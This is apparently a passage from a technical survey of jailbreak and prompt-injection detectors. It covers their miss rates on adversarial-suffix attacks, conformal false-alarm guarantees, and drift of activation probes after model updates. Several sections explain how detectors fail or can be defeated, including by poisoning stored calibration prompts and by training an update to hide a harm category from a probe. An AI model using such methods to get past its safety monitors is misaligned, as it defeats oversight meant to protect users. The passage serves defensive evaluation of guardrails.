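The SAA prompts in this test shared one underlying request, which may help explain why their scores were so close together. But MTK also missed most prompts built from other requests. When the researchers put 850 different harmful requests into the same template and suffixes, MTK caught 11.2 per cent on Llama 2, 0.7 per cent on Llama 3 and 1.8 per cent on Vicuna. Without the suffix, it caught more than 93 per cent on both Llama models.

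With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, no internal detector caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average over the twelve families. The detector with the highest average AUROC, MTK on Llama 3 at 0.962, caught 17.4 per cent.

Windowed perplexity, by contrast, caught every SAA prompt on three models at the same 1 per cent budget, because the suffixes are hard to predict. On Vicuna it caught only 25.2 per cent. Its average across all twelve families was between 8.5 and 17.1 per cent, but without SAA it was only 4 to 10 per cent.

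Some of the misses were ranking failures. On Llama 3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 on SAA, so it scored most of these attacks below most harmless prompts. Any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most harmless prompts.

A detector can also rank harmful prompts above harmless ones but tend to give the lowest scores to the harmful prompts that succeed as attacks. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained a score to recognise harmful intent from a model's attention patterns. They then wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates and recorded which ones got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1. The score still separated harmful from harmless wrapped prompts with an AUROC of 0.803, but it usually ranked the 27 successful attacks below the 73 failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220. At a threshold meant for 5 per cent false alarms, the gate caught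 42.5 per cent of the failed attacks and 14.8 per cent of the successful ones. A new threshold would change how many prompts the gate catches, but not how it ranks them.

New kinds of attack can also receive scores far below the threshold. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and kept those thresholds when testing other attacks. The miss rate ranged from 1 to 97 per cent. In every test with enough misses to measure, the detectors gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1 per cent or less, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

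Changing the reference data can fix detection of a missed family but may weaken detection elsewhere. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style ones and reset the threshold each time. On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8 to 32.4 per cent and on the other families from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent. A developer who adds reference examples to fix one problem, as in the Swahili repair, has to remeasure recall on everything else.

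These attackers used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors. Recall here is the share of attack prompts caught, whether or not they would have worked. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn the scores of past examples into guarantees about new ones. For a gate, the method compares a new input's score with the scores of *n* harmless calibration inputs:

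$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator is the number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as the new one, plus one for the new input itself. The gate fires when *p*(*x*) is at most *α*. With 200 calibration inputs and an *α* of 0.05, it fires when nine or fewer score at least as high as the new input. With fewer than 99 calibration inputs and an *α* of 0.01, it can never fire, because the smallest possible *p* is above 0.01.

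If the new input is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top fraction *α* of places is at most *α*. This holds whatever the distribution of scores, provided the developer fixed the scoring method before calibration. The places are equally likely because the inputs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new one would not change their joint distribution.

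The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how much the result can vary for one particular set. If scores are continuous, the true false-positive rate follows the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

With 200 inputs and a 5 per cent target, the true rate has a mean of 5.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 200 inputs and a 1 per cent target, the true rate has a 9 per cent chance of exceeding 2 per cent. Even with 1,600 inputs, Bates and colleagues consider it quite possible for the true rate to exceed 1.5 per cent when the target is 1 per cent.

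A stricter guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90 per cent, instead of on average. Meeting it raises the *p*-values, so the gate catches fewer out-of-distribution inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a *p* of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

Like the plain quantile rule, neither version controls recall. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied a conformal threshold with a 1 per cent target to GPT-4o's estimates of whether emails were phishing or spam. Compared with a threshold tuned on labelled examples, the false-positive rate fell from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent, but recall fell from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent. GPT-4o had used only ten different scores for the whole collection, which left few distinct thresholds to choose from.

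Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a more extreme case in which 99.8 per cent of a guard model's scores were at zero or one. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Energy and perplexity take many more values, so they should largely avoid this problem.

### When calibration data and traffic differ

If the harmless traffic no longer matches the calibration data, the false-positive rate can rise to

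$$\alpha+\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose a service sets its threshold for 1 per cent false alarms, and later 5 per cent of its harmless traffic arrives in a file format that was absent from the calibration data. If the detector flags every such file, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 5 = 5.95 per cent, almost exactly the limit of 6 per cent. The bound is of little practical help, because an operator rarely knows *ε* in advance.

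Bista and colleagues measured a milder shift. They calibrated a fine-tuned BERT classifier on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from another public collection. The false-positive rate was 2.1 per cent, against a target of 1 per cent. The rate stayed below the target in most of the other combinations of classifier and collection they reported, so a change of source doesn't always cause a failure.

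A larger shift can make a conformal threshold useless even when the model still classifies most inputs correctly. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes language models that classify network traffic by outputting a set of labels that should contain the correct one 90 per cent of the time. The researchers set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another. Two of the models still ranked the correct label first for 77 to 78 per cent of the inputs, but none of their label sets contained it. The threshold reflected how confident the models had been on the first dataset.

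Calibration can fail in the same way when the harmless examples are too alike. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that answer emails. It measures how much an agent's reply overlaps with the emails the agent has retrieved, because a malicious instruction can spread by getting each agent to copy it. DonkeyRail doesn't use likelihood or energy, but like the other gates, it compares a score with a threshold.

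Xiao collected 192 harmless replies from each of two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and set a threshold for each model just above its fourth-highest score. This rule allows up to three alerts on those replies, but there were none, so the four highest scores must have been tied. The guardrail then scored 192 new harmless replies from each model to requests with different templates and source formats. It flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8 per cent) and 69 of Sol's (35.9 per cent).

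The stricter, calibrated threshold also lowered the guardrail's recall. Of 19 Luna replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, DonkeyRail caught 11 at the default threshold but only one at the calibrated threshold. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the false alarms.

The 192 calibration replies came from 24 request templates. Replies to the same template tend to resemble each other, so the set probably contained much less information than 192 unrelated replies would. A service that takes its calibration prompts from a few large customers could have the same problem.

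### After a model update

A model update can move the scores even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear probes trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts using a model's hidden states. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, with two of the updates tested on two datasets each.

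The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
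| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The multiplier is larger than the ratio of these two figures because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. With a probe at a slightly deeper layer, the share of prompts flagged in a set of safe but dangerous-sounding questions rose from 5.3 to 48.0 per cent.

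The failure in the last row is more dangerous because users would not notice it. The gate raised fewer false alarms while its recall fell by half. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 tests, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed all eleven failures.

The largest changes came mostly from updates that turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions. The first group had nine tests, all on base models, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The second group also had nine tests, mostly of updates to models that already followed instructions, and only three crossed either limit. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

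In a more controlled experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on two safety datasets. With equal amounts of training, the safety datasets moved the false-positive rate 5 to 7 times as far from its target as Alpaca did, on a logarithmic scale. The researchers suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm. They ran each kind of training only once, and one of the safety datasets contained some of the test prompts. The drift did not grow with more training and was largest after the shortest run, 25 steps.

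### Shift and spread

Most of the drift came from changes in the average and the spread of the harmless scores. If those scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate after an update is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

where *T* is the old threshold, *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>1</sub> are the new mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold flags 1 per cent. Raising the mean to 0.5 increases false alarms to 3.4 per cent, and widening the standard deviation to 1.2 increases them to 2.6 per cent. Both changes together give 6.4 per cent.

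Shire and Kim tested this account without assuming a normal distribution. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. This estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5 per cent of 63 tests planned in advance. In the 22 tests where the rate had moved noticeably, it was that close in 77.3 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent when they shifted the scores without stretching them.

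Ranking can also worsen after an update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. After fine-tuning with small added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, depending on the method. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that far in only 1 to 3 per cent. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for prompts the model should refuse were the least fragile.

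Duan's results differ from Shire and Kim's partly because Duan pooled six layers of each model, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where each probe worked best. Shire and Kim found larger falls in AUROC at other layers. The studies also used different models and tasks, and nobody has separated these causes. A developer has to check both the ranking and the threshold after an update.

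### When resetting the threshold works

The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the first nine tests, and the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair needs no new labels, but the developer must have kept the prompts themselves, because the old scores can't be used to set a threshold for the new model. The stored prompts must also come from the same population as the traffic, so resetting a threshold on Dolly prompts would repeat the error that Tehabsim and colleagues found.

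Setting a new threshold doesn't always restore the old recall. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, recall with the new threshold was 35.1 per cent, down from 39.6 per cent before the update. In most of the other tests, recall stayed close to the old level or rose above it.

Aligning the updated model's hidden states with the old ones is less reliable. Duan found that alignment repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two kinds of alignment without changing the threshold, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind and in 13 of 27 with the other.

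An attacker who can add to the stored prompts can disable the gate. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of 1,000 stored prompts flags about ten. If those ten are harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold rises above every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, this attack lowered recall to between 0.6 and 1.7 per cent.

Checking the false-positive rate also can't reveal a loss of recall that affects only harmful prompts. In another experiment, the researchers trained an update to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five runs, and neither AUROC nor a check on harmless prompts detected the loss. A small set of labelled harmful prompts did, although the researchers designed that check after seeing the attack's results.

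### What an update could do to energy, perplexity and distance

The probes in these studies were trained on harmful examples, so they are classifiers, not out-of-distribution detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how windowed perplexity drifts when the traffic changes. None of these studies measured how perplexity, energy or Mahalanobis distance drifts when the model changes, so what follows is inferred from the formulas.

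Perplexity would drift if an update made ordinary prompts slightly harder or easier to predict. Suppose the average loss on harmless prompts is 3 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold that gives 1 per cent false alarms is about 4.16 nats, a perplexity of 64. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 nats to every prompt's average loss, the ranking of prompts stays the same, but the false alarm rate at that threshold rises to 2.7 per cent.

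A new tokenizer could have a larger effect. If it splits the same text into 20 per cent fewer tokens and the total log-likelihood doesn't change, an average loss of 3 nats per token rises to 3.75, and the perplexity rises from 20 to 43.

Energy could drift without any change in the model's answers, because shifting every logit by the same amount changes the energy but not the probabilities. In the EUA experiment, the retained answer closest to the threshold had an energy 3.3 below it. An update that lowered every logit by slightly more than 3.3 would make the gate reject that answer.

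Mahalanobis distance may be more sensitive to updates than a linear probe, because it responds to movement in any direction in the feature space, while a probe responds only to movement along one. After Shire and Kim's longest Alpaca run, the average features of harmless prompts had moved 16.1 standard deviations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost at right angles to the probe's direction.

If the features were independent and normally distributed, the squared distance of a harmless prompt would average 4,096 before the update, with a standard deviation of about 91. The update would add about 260 to that average, and a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms would then flag roughly 70 per cent of harmless prompts. Real features are correlated, so the actual figure could be very different. Still, a small effect on a probe is not evidence that a distance-based detector is safe.

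Like O3, NVIDIA's perplexity filter scores prompts with a separate model, so it avoids this kind of drift. Its threshold can still fail when the traffic changes.
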